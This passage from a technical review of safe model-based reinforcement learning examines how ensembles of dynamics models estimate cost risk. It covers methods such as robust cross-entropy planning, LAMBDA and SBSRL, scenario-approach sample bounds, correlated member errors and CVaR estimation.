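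If the true distance lies within the members' range, the penalty makes the robot needlessly cautious about the wide route, where an error of a metre makes no difference to the cost. But if the true distance on that route is 0.4 metres, the robot incurs a cost of 20 under the worst-member rule. Wide disagreement is evidence that the models are poor, but it affects the worst-member rule only if some member's prediction crosses the boundary.

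### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues use the worst-member rule inside a planner. They train four networks for a simulated point robot and five for a car, each on 80% of the data. To evaluate a sequence of eight actions, every network simulates its own trajectory, and a classifier labels each predicted state as safe (0) or unsafe (1). The reward is the average over the $B$ networks, but the cost is

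$$\sum_{t} \beta^t \max_{b=1,\dots,B} c(s^b_{t+1}).$$

Taking the maximum at every step is stricter than taking the largest total. If two networks each predict one violation, at different steps, this sum counts both. The distinction disappears when the planner accepts only sequences with no predicted violation, as it does here:

1. Draw 500 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Discard every sequence that is unsafe under any network, and keep the 12 remaining sequences with the highest reward, or all of them if fewer than 12 remain.
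3. If no sequence is safe, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to the kept sequences and repeat, up to eight times. Then execute the first action of the best sequence and plan again.

The discount $\beta = 0.4$ affects only step 3, where a violation in the fourth predicted state counts 0.064 times as much as an immediate one. The planner therefore gives priority to avoiding the earliest violations.

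Two baselines subtract a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation instead of discarding the sequence. One improves its sequences iteratively, and the other picks the best of 5,000 random ones. The table gives average violations in the first 10,000 training steps, over three random seeds.

| Task | Discard unsafe sequences | Penalty, iterative search | Penalty, random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
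| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

This is because the penalised search can update its Gaussian using unsafe sequences. If, for example, only 4 of the 500 sequences near an obstacle are safe, it still keeps 12, so two thirds of the sequences that shape the next Gaussian are unsafe. The robust method uses only the four safe ones. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the work, also compared the three optimisers using the same dynamics model, cost model and random seed, and the robust method again had the lowest cost.

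These results are strong evidence for discarding unsafe sequences, but they provide little evidence about the value of using the worst member's prediction. Liu and colleagues gave the baselines the same ensemble and trajectory sampling method, so only the optimiser differed. The right control would have been a planner that discarded sequences according to the average prediction.

The ensemble also covers only part of what the agent has to learn. All the networks share one cost classifier, and if it labels an unsafe state as safe, every simulated trajectory through that state looks safe. The classifier has to learn from violations, which is one reason the agent can't avoid them early in training. The more recent planner in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) also discards unsafe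 trajectories but picks a new ensemble member at random for each simulated step.

### LAMBDA

An eight-step plan can miss dangers beyond its last step. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, which trains a policy instead of planning and adds critics, networks that estimate the reward and cost still to come after a simulated trajectory ends. The agent receives only camera images, and its world model is a recurrent network like those in ActSafe's image version.

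LAMBDA does not use an ensemble. It trains one world model and approximates the posterior over its weights with SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian. SWAG records the weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian to them. As and colleagues chose it because training several large world models would take more computation and memory. At each policy update:

1. LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from the Gaussian.
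2. Each resulting model simulates 15 steps from states in the agent's recorded experience, and the critics estimate what follows.
3. The largest of the five reward estimates becomes the objective, and the largest of the five cost estimates enters the constraint.
4. An augmented Lagrangian method updates the policy. It raises the weight on cost while the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

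The agent is thus optimistic about reward, to encourage exploration, and pessimistic about cost. The highest reward and highest cost estimates can come from different models. Yarden As and colleagues assume that the true model is among the plausible ones, but the five sampled models may all be far from it.

SWAG may also understate the worst case, because all five models have weights close to those from a single training run. To spread the recorded weights out, As and colleagues vary the learning rate in cycles, but separately trained networks would probably disagree more. Some of the pessimism comes from the randomness of the simulated trajectory behind each estimate rather than from model error. Even if all five models were identical, the largest of five independent Gaussian estimates would be on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean.

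As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety-Gym tasks, with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. It was the only method in the comparison to meet the limit on every task at the end of training. The last column below converts the reported cost per training step to cost per 1,000 steps.

| Task | Cost after training | Average cost during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 |
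| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA learns policies that end up safe, but on five of the six tasks its average cost during training was above the limit. The exception is PointPush1, where the robot never learned to push a box to the goal because the box hid the goal from its camera. With a partly transparent box, it solved the task safely. As and colleagues leave safety during training as an open problem.

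They also tested a version of LAMBDA that averages the five models instead of taking the largest estimates. It found policies that were less safe and earned lower rewards, and it failed to solve PointButton1. This supports using the extremes, although averaging removed optimism about reward as well as pessimism about cost. They also ran the planner of Liu and colleagues on the same world model, and it did considerably worse than LAMBDA. The planner failed to find goals that were out of view, whereas LAMBDA typically turned the robot until the goal appeared.

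### Keeping a distance from the limit

A Lagrangian method reacts to a violation after the policy has crossed the limit. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, replaced it with a barrier. Their method, CERL, also replaces SWAG with an ensemble. It evaluates the policy under every member and maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\Big(d - \max_m J_c(\pi, f_m)\Big).$$

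(The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, which would suit minimisation.) The logarithm falls without bound as the worst member's cost approaches the limit $d$. Its gradient, which pushes the cost away from the limit, is proportional to $\eta$ divided by the remaining slack, so it is 50 times larger at a slack of 0.1 than at a slack of 5. The optimiser also takes shorter steps near the limit.

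On three Safety-Gym tasks with extra obstacles, CERL was the only method to stay within the limit of 25 throughout 5 million training steps. LAMBDA and CPO, a standard algorithm without a dynamics model, took about 1.5 million steps to come within the limit. LAMBDA ended with a slightly higher reward on one task.

Yarden As and colleagues believe that the optimiser was crucial. This is plausible, since the later ActSafe agent was no longer safe during learning when a Lagrangian method replaced its barrier. But CERL changed both the optimiser and the source of the models, so the ensemble's contribution can't be separated out from the experiment. As and colleagues also concede that the conditions for a guarantee, including a safe initial policy and smooth dynamics, are practically impossible to verify.

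### SBSRL: a proof for a finite set of models

Nothing shows that a handful of models is enough for the robust cross-entropy method, LAMBDA or CERL. Vignola and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large set of random models is enough. Their algorithm, SBSRL, uses a Gaussian process, and the norm bound $B$ now limits how far the true dynamics can be from a known prior mean.

1. Before learning starts, draw $M$ complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process prior.
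2. Before episode $n$, clip every function to the current confidence interval, $\mu_n(z) \pm \beta_n\sigma_n(z)$, at each input $z$.
3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, subject to $J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta$ for every clipped function $f_n^m$. The policy must also visit states with at least a set amount of total uncertainty.
4. Run the policy for one episode, update the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

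If one of the initial functions is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics $f^*$ at every input, it stays within $\zeta$ after clipping, as long as the intervals contain the true values. For example, if the true value is 0.7 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.9, clipping a function value of 1.1 moves it to 0.9 and reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.2.

The tightening $\Delta_\zeta$ allows for the error that remains. With $d_x$ state coordinates, the close function misplaces the next state by at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ blurs this error, so it changes the expected future cost by at most $TC_{\max}\zeta\sqrt{d_x}/\sigma_w$. Over $T$ steps this adds up to

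$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Let $f_n^{\text{close}}$ be the close function after clipping. For any policy that passes the test in step 3,

$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \le J_c(\pi, f_n^{\text{close}}) + \Delta_\zeta \le d - \Delta_\zeta + \Delta_\zeta = d.$$

The safety theorem states that this holds in all episodes with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. One $\delta$ bounds the probability that no initial function is close to the truth, and the other bounds the probability that the confidence intervals fail. The agent doesn't need to identify the close function, because it enforces the limit on all of them. But the algorithm draws its functions only once, so if none is close, the bad draw can affect every later episode.

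Vignola and colleagues note that clipping to the prior's own bounds would be enough for safety, so safety does not depend on learning from the data. The later clipping matters for reward because it removes implausible dynamics that would otherwise keep ruling out good policies.

The uncertainty requirement in step 3 replaces an exploration bonus. It has no effect when the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, and learning stops once no safe policy can meet it. A second theorem shows that learning stops after finitely many episodes. The final reward is then within a chosen tolerance of the best reward among policies that can be reached from a known safe policy along a continuous path of policies, all safe by some margin. In the pendulum task, SBSRL approached its best reward faster than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

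### How many samples the lemma requires

The number $M$ comes from a lemma by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Its proof starts with the probability that a random function from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere, written $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$. The small-ball exponent $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the tolerance shrinks. Moving the target from zero to a fixed function of norm at most $B$ reduces the probability by a factor of at most $e^{-B^2/2}$. All $d_x$ coordinates have to be close at once, and their draws are independent, so one sample succeeds with probability at least

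$$p = \exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)\right).$$

All $M$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ gives

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The true dynamics are fixed here. They need not be a random draw from the prior, which the usual scenario bounds would require.

For four state dimensions, $B = 1$, an illustrative exponent of $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the probability is $p = e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ and the lemma requires about 1,200 samples. With five samples, the guaranteed probability that at least one is close is only $1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 1.2\%$. The actual probability may be higher, because $p$ is a lower bound. The requirement rises steeply if the problem becomes harder:

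| State dimensions | $B$ | $\phi$ | Samples required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 66,000 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 109,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 490,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because an exponent of 1 implies a loose tolerance. If the prior variance is 1, a random value falls within $\zeta$ of zero with probability $e^{-1}$ when $\zeta \approx 0.48$, and staying within the tolerance at every input with the same probability requires a larger $\zeta$. With $T = 50$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, the tightening would then be at least 24,000, although no episode can cost more than 50. Reducing the tightening to 1 requires a tolerance of 0.00002, which raises the exponent to at least 11 and the number of samples the lemma requires to more than $10^{20}$.

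The safety theorem is therefore correct, but in this example the algorithm needs more samples than anyone could run. An accurate prior with small variance and small $B$ would help a great deal. Prajapat and colleagues show that, for a squared exponential kernel, their bound on the number of samples grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\zeta$ as the tolerance $\zeta$ shrinks. They used up to 20 million samples to plot the reachable states of a simulated car.

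### Thirty samples, then five networks

Vignola and colleagues call the lemma a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice; their Gaussian process experiments used 30. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five seeds each, SBSRL met its constraint in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean model violated it on both tasks.

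These runs also departed from the theory by using a fixed penalty for breaking the limit instead of a strict constraint, and, in the main experiments, by drawing a new random value at every simulated step rather than following one function throughout. In a separate comparison, the sampling method made little difference on these tasks. Functions drawn once from the prior, as in the theorem, also produced no violations, while functions redrawn from the posterior before every episode led to small violations on the cart-pole.

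The deep version replaces the sampled functions with an ensemble of five networks, all trained on the data. It builds on MBPO, but its cost critic takes the member's index as an extra input, so it learns a separate cost estimate for each member. The policy must satisfy the limit under all five. Vignola and colleagues call this version an "empirical heuristic" that the Gaussian process theorems do not cover.

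They tested SBSRL on five simulated tasks: a cart-pole, a humanoid, a quadruped, a race car and a navigation task. Each agent first trained offline on recorded data from a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy. Five offline runs, each followed by five online runs, gave 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout online training and earned more reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER. Constraining only the average of the five cost estimates gave similar rewards but less reliable safety. The robust cross-entropy experiments lacked this comparison, which is good evidence that enforcing the limit on each member helps. However, all five offline runs for a task used the same dataset, so the 25 runs are less varied than they would be with separate datasets.

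The hardware test followed SOOPER's race-car experiment, with a cost limit of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the ensemble and critics on them. Over the next 75 episodes, with three random seeds, SBSRL improved on this policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit. The version that constrained only the mean had higher costs. The experiment shows that the method can work on a real car, but three seeds are too few to show how often it would fail.

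In a sweep over ensemble size on the simulated cart-pole, again with 25 runs per setting, five members were enough to keep the agent safe throughout learning. Larger ensembles kept the cost further below the limit and earned slightly less reward. This is expected, since adding members to an ensemble can only raise its worst predicted cost.

### Why five can be enough

The lemma requires one function that is close to the truth at every state and action and in every coordinate, which is much more than safety requires. To keep the policy within the cost limit, it is enough for one member to predict a cost for that policy at least as high as the true cost, and a quite inaccurate model can do that. If the true cost is at the median of what independent models would predict, each model has an even chance of predicting at least that much, so all five predict too little only $1/32$ of the time, or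 about 3%.

The training data also help, because the lemma covers functions drawn from the prior, before the agent has learned anything, whereas every network on the race car had already trained on 25,000 transitions. The networks' errors near the recorded paths were probably small, and the first online policies would have stayed near those paths. The limit also allows light contact with the tyres, which leaves room for the remaining errors.

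The 3% figure still assumes that the policy was chosen without using the models and that the members' errors are independent. A learning agent tends to violate both assumptions, because model exploitation favours policies whose cost all five members underestimate, and the members share an architecture and most or all of their data. If a tyre has moved since the agent collected those data, all five can predict a clear path where it now stands, and adding more networks trained on the same data may not correct the error.

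## How few members limit estimates of rare outcomes

All five members of an ensemble can underestimate cost because they share errors, but also because five is a small sample. To isolate the effect of sample size, suppose, generously, that the members are independent draws from the right posterior and that the designer fixed the policy before looking at them. Each member then predicts one expected cost for the policy, and under the posterior the true value behaves like a sixth draw from the same distribution.

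### What five independent draws can say

Each of the six costs (the five members' predictions and the true cost) is equally likely to be the largest, so the true cost exceeds the worst member's prediction with probability 1/6. If that prediction is exactly at the cost limit, the policy has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the limit. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

A designer who tolerates a 5% chance of exceeding the limit needs to know the 95% quantile, the level that the true cost exceeds with probability 5%. Five draws all fall below this level with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so the worst of them reaches it 23% of the time. To reach it with 95% confidence, the designer needs 59 draws, the smallest $M$ for which $0.95^M \le 0.05$. Reaching the 99% quantile with the same confidence takes 299 draws.

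The spread is computed from all five predictions instead of only the largest, but it is also a rough estimate. Let $s$ be the sample standard deviation, with $M-1$ in the denominator, and $\sigma$ the true one. If the costs are Gaussian, $4s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ runs from $0.60s$ to $2.87s$. About 9% of the time, $s$ is less than half of $\sigma$. The earlier formula for the spread divides by $M$ instead, which raises this figure to 13%. An agent that uses the spread at thousands of states will usually meet many where it is far too small.

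With five ensemble members, the interval $\bar\mu \pm 1.96s$ contains the next draw only about 85% of the time. For 95%, a safety margin needs a multiplier of $2.776 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/5} \approx 3.04$, where 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution and the square root accounts for the error in the mean.

| Members | Chance that the true cost exceeds the worst member's | Chance that the worst member reaches the 95% quantile | 95% interval for $\sigma/s$ | Multiplier for a 95% prediction interval |
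| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 17% | 23% | 0.60–2.87 | 3.04 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 64% | 0.76–1.46 | 2.14 |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95% | 0.85–1.22 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.88–1.16 | 1.99 |

Twenty ensemble members are enough to give a usable estimate of the standard deviation, but with so few, the designer must assume a shape for the distribution to estimate the 95% quantile.

### The scenario approach

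In robust optimisation, a design must satisfy a constraint for every value of an unknown parameter, and there are often infinitely many values. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, draw $N$ random values, called scenarios, and enforce the constraint only for those. The designer thereby accepts robustness against the large majority of situations instead of all of them (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009). The violation probability $V$ is the chance that the design breaks the constraint in a new random scenario. In model-based safe reinforcement learning, the design is a policy, each scenario is a dynamics model, and the constraint is the cost limit.

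For a policy fixed in advance, if $V$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the probability that all $N$ scenarios are safe is below $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Setting this bound to 0.05 with $N = 5$ gives $\epsilon \approx 0.45$. A designer who finds the policy safe in all five ensemble members can therefore say with 95% confidence only that it breaks the limit in at most 45% of plausible models.

$V$ is the percentage of models in which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, not the percentage of episodes. If $V$ is 5% and the real environment matches one of those models, the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit in every episode.

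### Optimising on the same scenarios

A learning agent chooses its policy as it learns. Suppose a planner considers 500 candidates, each of which breaks the limit in half of all plausible models. Each candidate has a 1/32 chance of passing all five ensemble members, so about 16 of these bad candidates pass on average. The planner then picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

If the designer lists the candidates before drawing the models, a larger sample solves the problem. With 1,000 candidates, 194 scenarios are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every candidate that passes has a violation probability of at most 5%. For candidates that vary continuously, Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that the solution $x^*$ of a convex problem with $d$ decision variables satisfies

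$$\Pr[V(x^*) > \epsilon] \le \sum_{k<d} \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-k}\,\epsilon^k.$$

Here $d$ is the number of decision variables, not the cost limit. With one variable, the right-hand side is $(1-\epsilon)^N$ again. Each further variable adds a term, because the optimiser can use it to fit one more scenario. Campi and Garatti call a scenario a support constraint if removing it would change the solution, and a convex problem has at most $d$ of them. The solution depends on these scenarios, so only the remaining scenarios test it.

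One of their examples is the narrowest strip that contains a set of random points in the plane. Its variables are width, slope and height, so $d = 3$. A strip fitted to 1,650 points contains at least 99% of the probability with confidence $1 - 10^{-5}$. Integrating the bound over $\epsilon$ shows that the average violation probability is at most $d/(N+1)$, and the strip's average equals this bound. A strip fitted to five points would therefore miss half of all new points on average, although it contains all five.

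With five scenarios and 95% confidence, the bound on $V$ rises from 45% for one variable to 66% for two, 81% for three and 99% for five. With six or more variables, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. A policy with 1,000 parameters would need about 21,000 scenarios to bound the violation probability at 5%, and policy networks are often much larger. The bound can't be improved in general, because it is exact for problems that always have $d$ support constraints. These figures also depend on convexity, which a neural network policy lacks.

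Later work replaces $d$ with the complexity of the solution, which is the size of the smallest set of scenarios that would reproduce it. According to *Scen-Opt* (2026), the risk bound then depends on the number of scenarios, this complexity and the confidence level. The theory extends to nonconvex problems, but *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that scenarios can matter there even when their constraints are not active at the solution. If removing any one member would change a policy trained on rollouts from all five, the policy's complexity equals the number of scenarios, and none are left to test it.

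Another option is to require a margin on each sampled constraint. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, gives an example in which a solution satisfies five random constraints but has a violation probability of 20%. Requiring a margin $\gamma$ on the same five constraints removes the violations. Lauer's general bound does not depend explicitly on the number of variables, needs no convexity and holds for every candidate solution at once. The bound is the sum of three terms: the average shortfall from the margin, a measure of how flexible the constraint functions are, divided by $\gamma$, and $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$. For $N = 5$ scenarios and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.55, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 600 scenarios.

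A designer could also train the policy on some members and test the finished policy on new ones. The bound for a fixed policy then applies, but 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5% requires 59 new networks. If the policy fails and the designer retrains it in response, the next test needs another new set.

### Members that share their errors

The analysis so far assumes that ensemble members are independent draws from the correct posterior. In practice, members share an architecture, a training procedure and most or all of their data. Exact posterior samples are also based on the same data, so sharing data isn't a flaw in itself. But with ordinary training, noise in the data can shift every member in the same direction, as in the linear example with two weights.

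Suppose each member's prediction differs from the posterior mean by a shared error plus an individual one. If the total variance $\sigma^2$ is right and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected sample variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of members. As the ensemble grows, the spread settles at 71% of the correct value with $\rho = 0.5$ and at 32% with $\rho = 0.9$. $M$ correlated members estimate the mean as precisely as $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2.

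Correlation between members harms tail estimates more. If the shared and individual errors are both Gaussian and members have correlation $\rho = 0.5$, the worst of 59 members reaches the 95% quantile only 49% of the time, compared with 95% for independent members. Restoring 95% confidence would take roughly 20,000 members, because at least one member's individual error must be extreme enough to offset a shared error in the wrong direction.

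Sampling error and a wrong distribution therefore need different remedies. In an earlier example, 3% of the posterior lay on models in which a policy's cost was 30 instead of about 8, with a limit of 10. Five exact posterior draws have an 86% chance of including none of these high-cost models, while 99 draws have less than a 5% chance. Adding members reduces this sampling error. If ordinary training never produces a high-cost model from these data, however, even an ensemble of 10,000 members won't include one. A designer can check for sampling error by enlarging the ensemble until the spread and the worst predicted cost stop changing, but stable values don't show that the distribution is right.

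### Tail averages and fitted tails

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. It is an attractive safety measure because, unlike a quantile, it reflects how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. But estimating it takes more information about the tail, which a small ensemble lacks. Each of five members carries 20% of the probability, so the worst 20%, 5% and 1% of cases all lie within the member with the highest cost. The estimates of CVaR at 80%, 95% and 99% therefore all equal that member's cost. For Gaussian costs, this estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the true CVaR is 1.40 standard deviations above it at 80%, 2.06 at 95% and 2.67 at 99%.

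CVaR can also apply to the randomness within each model. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) computes CVaR for each member's predicted risk and requires the worst member's value to stay below a threshold. *BCPPO* (2026) describes 2024 work by Stachowicz and Levine that applies CVaR to an ensemble of critics, each predicting a distribution of returns, so the result reflects both randomness and disagreement between critics. Pooling the two can make the result look more precise than it is. With 2,000 rollouts from each of five members, the worst 5% contains 500 rollouts, but all of them may come from the same member. More rollouts improve the estimate of the aleatoric tail but not of the epistemic tail, which still depends on five models.

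A cautious risk measure does not make up for missing models. In an experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), an agent can take a short route through three hazardous cells, where about 27% of drives end in a crash, or a longer safe route. It plans from a fixed dataset with few observations of the hazards. An agent that minimised CVaR under a single best-estimate model still took the dangerous route while data on the hazards were scarce. An agent that used the same risk measure with a set of plausible models avoided it throughout. With so few observations, a single estimate can miss the danger. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash risk of about 10%. Five visits to one of them would then pass without a crash 59% of the time, in which case the best estimate of its risk would be zero.

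To see beyond the largest member, a designer can fit a distribution. For a Gaussian,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile and $\varphi$ the standard normal density. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the Gaussian CVaR in its safety constraint, with a learned distribution instead of a handful of members. With five members, the formula inherits the error in $s$. An upper bound that covers 95% of a Gaussian distribution with 95% confidence needs a multiplier of 4.2 on $s$, compared with 1.645 if $\sigma$ is known.

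Assuming a Gaussian shape is a bigger problem, because five points are too few to test that assumption. In the example where 3% of models have a cost of 30, five members might predict costs around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Gaussian formula then gives a 95% CVaR of about 9, below the limit of 10. The true value is more than 21, because the worst 5% of cases includes all the high-cost models.

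A common method in offline reinforcement learning trains many critics and uses the lowest estimate of future reward. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) say this often takes a large ensemble. They replace the minimum with the worst point in an ellipsoid fitted to the mean and covariance of sampled values for all actions in a state. The ellipsoid accounts for how errors for different actions are correlated, which separate minima ignore. But the covariance of five samples has rank at most four, so with five or more actions the ellipsoid would be flat in at least one direction, allowing no uncertainty about that combination of action values.

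### Cheaper members

Chenreddy and Delage get their samples from an epinet, a network with an additional random input. Each new value of this input gives another member without further training, so drawing thousands of samples is practical. They warn, however, that without regularisation the training loss can collapse all the samples to a single estimate, leaving a spread of zero however many are drawn.

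EDAC keeps the ensemble small but penalizes critics during training when they respond similarly to changes in the action. This makes them more likely to disagree, but the size of their disagreement then depends partly on the penalty weight the designer chooses, and not only on the data.

BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing most weights among its members. Member $i$ multiplies a shared weight matrix $W$, entry by entry, by $r_i s_i^\top$, where the vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ are specific to that member. For a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, five members need 42,000 weights instead of 200,000. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set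 of small photos, and measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members predict the same probabilities.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Heavily corrupted images | House numbers, unlike the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

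BatchEnsemble's members made nearly identical predictions, and in a smaller test on handwritten digits their weights were nearly identical too. Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that they used smaller networks and trained them for less time than the original BatchEnsemble work, and they did not test regression. Still, a safety margin proportional to the members' disagreement would have been far smaller with BatchEnsemble than with separately trained networks, however many members BatchEnsemble had.

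### Studies that vary the ensemble size

Most evidence on ensemble size concerns reward. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train a policy offline on rollouts that often last hundreds of steps, each simulated by a single ensemble member. They argue that small ensembles are inadequate because model errors accumulate over such long rollouts, so they use 100 members. The table shows the average normalised reward on four groups of tasks.

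| Tasks | 100 members | 20 members | 5 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

The comparison somewhat favours the large ensemble, because Ni and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned with 100 members. They consider 100 close to the practical limit of what ensembling can offer on these tasks. Their policy maximises average reward over the members, and estimating an average takes fewer samples than estimating a tail. If increasing the ensemble from 20 to 100 members still improves results for an average, enforcing a constraint on rare costs would probably take at least as many members.

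Other studies found that smaller ensembles were enough. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports lower performance with one dynamics model than with three, but no obvious difference among three, five and seven. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gains from additional value functions levelled off at about 10. Both results are weak evidence about safety, because a rare, severe failure may barely change the average reward. Vignola and colleagues did measure cost and found that five members were enough, but their sweep covered only the cart-pole task.

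Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that a small ensemble may bias the policy, while a large one takes more computation and memory. Their method uses the ensemble only to propose a new policy. It checks the proposal on real trajectories from the current policy, weighting each by how likely the new policy is to produce the same actions, relative to the current one. The method deploys the new policy only if a Student-t upper bound on its expected cost is below a threshold. The check therefore doesn't depend on the number of members or on their errors, although they tested only a version without a dynamics model.

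The bound assumes that the average of the weighted costs is roughly normal, which requires many trajectories when violations are rare. If none of the recorded trajectories contains a violation, every weighted cost is zero and so is the upper bound, however often the new policy would violate the constraint.

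## How uncertainty is carried through multi-step predictions

A cost limit applies to a whole episode, but the spread among the ensemble members' predictions describes a single step. Judging a policy therefore requires chaining many predictions together and choosing which member makes each one. That choice alone can change the predicted uncertainty severalfold.

### Keeping or redrawing the member

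Chua and colleagues compared several ways of simulating a plan in PETS. All of them except averaging follow a set of simulated copies of the robot, called particles.

- Keeping: each particle follows one member for the whole rollout.
- Redrawing: each particle picks a new member at random at every step.
- Averaging: a single particle follows the ensemble's mean prediction, which discards the uncertainty.
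- Moment matching: at every step, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance replaces the cloud of particles.

Suppose each member's prediction of a robot's position has a constant drift error per step, the drifts have standard deviation $b$ across members, and errors add. After $T$ steps, a particle that keeps its member is off by $T$ times that member's drift, so the standard deviation across particles is $Tb$. A particle that redraws its member at each step adds up $T$ independent drifts with total variance $Tb^2$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{T}\,b$. For 25 steps, the standard deviations are $25b$ and $5b$.

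Let $b$ be 2 centimetres, and suppose that on average the members predict the robot will end 30 centimetres clear of an unsafe zone. If the drifts are Gaussian, keeping the same member for every step gives a 27% chance of ending inside the zone. Redrawing the member at each step gives 0.13%, so the plan would satisfy a 1% chance constraint. The real robot has one set of dynamics, and its drift does not change at random from step to step. Redrawing therefore understates the tail risk from persistent model error, although it leaves the average final position unchanged.

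*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the same effect with the system $x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + \theta + w_k$, where $\theta$ is an unknown offset and $w_k$ is noise. This system pulls back towards zero, which limits how far errors accumulate. Even so, the offset contributes 20 times its own standard deviation to the long-run standard deviation of the state if it stays constant, and only 3.2 times if it is redrawn at each step. The paper treats the constant offset as a Gaussian process with a long length-scale and the redrawn offset as one with a short length-scale. Redrawing is therefore reasonable if the model's error changes quickly from one state to the next.

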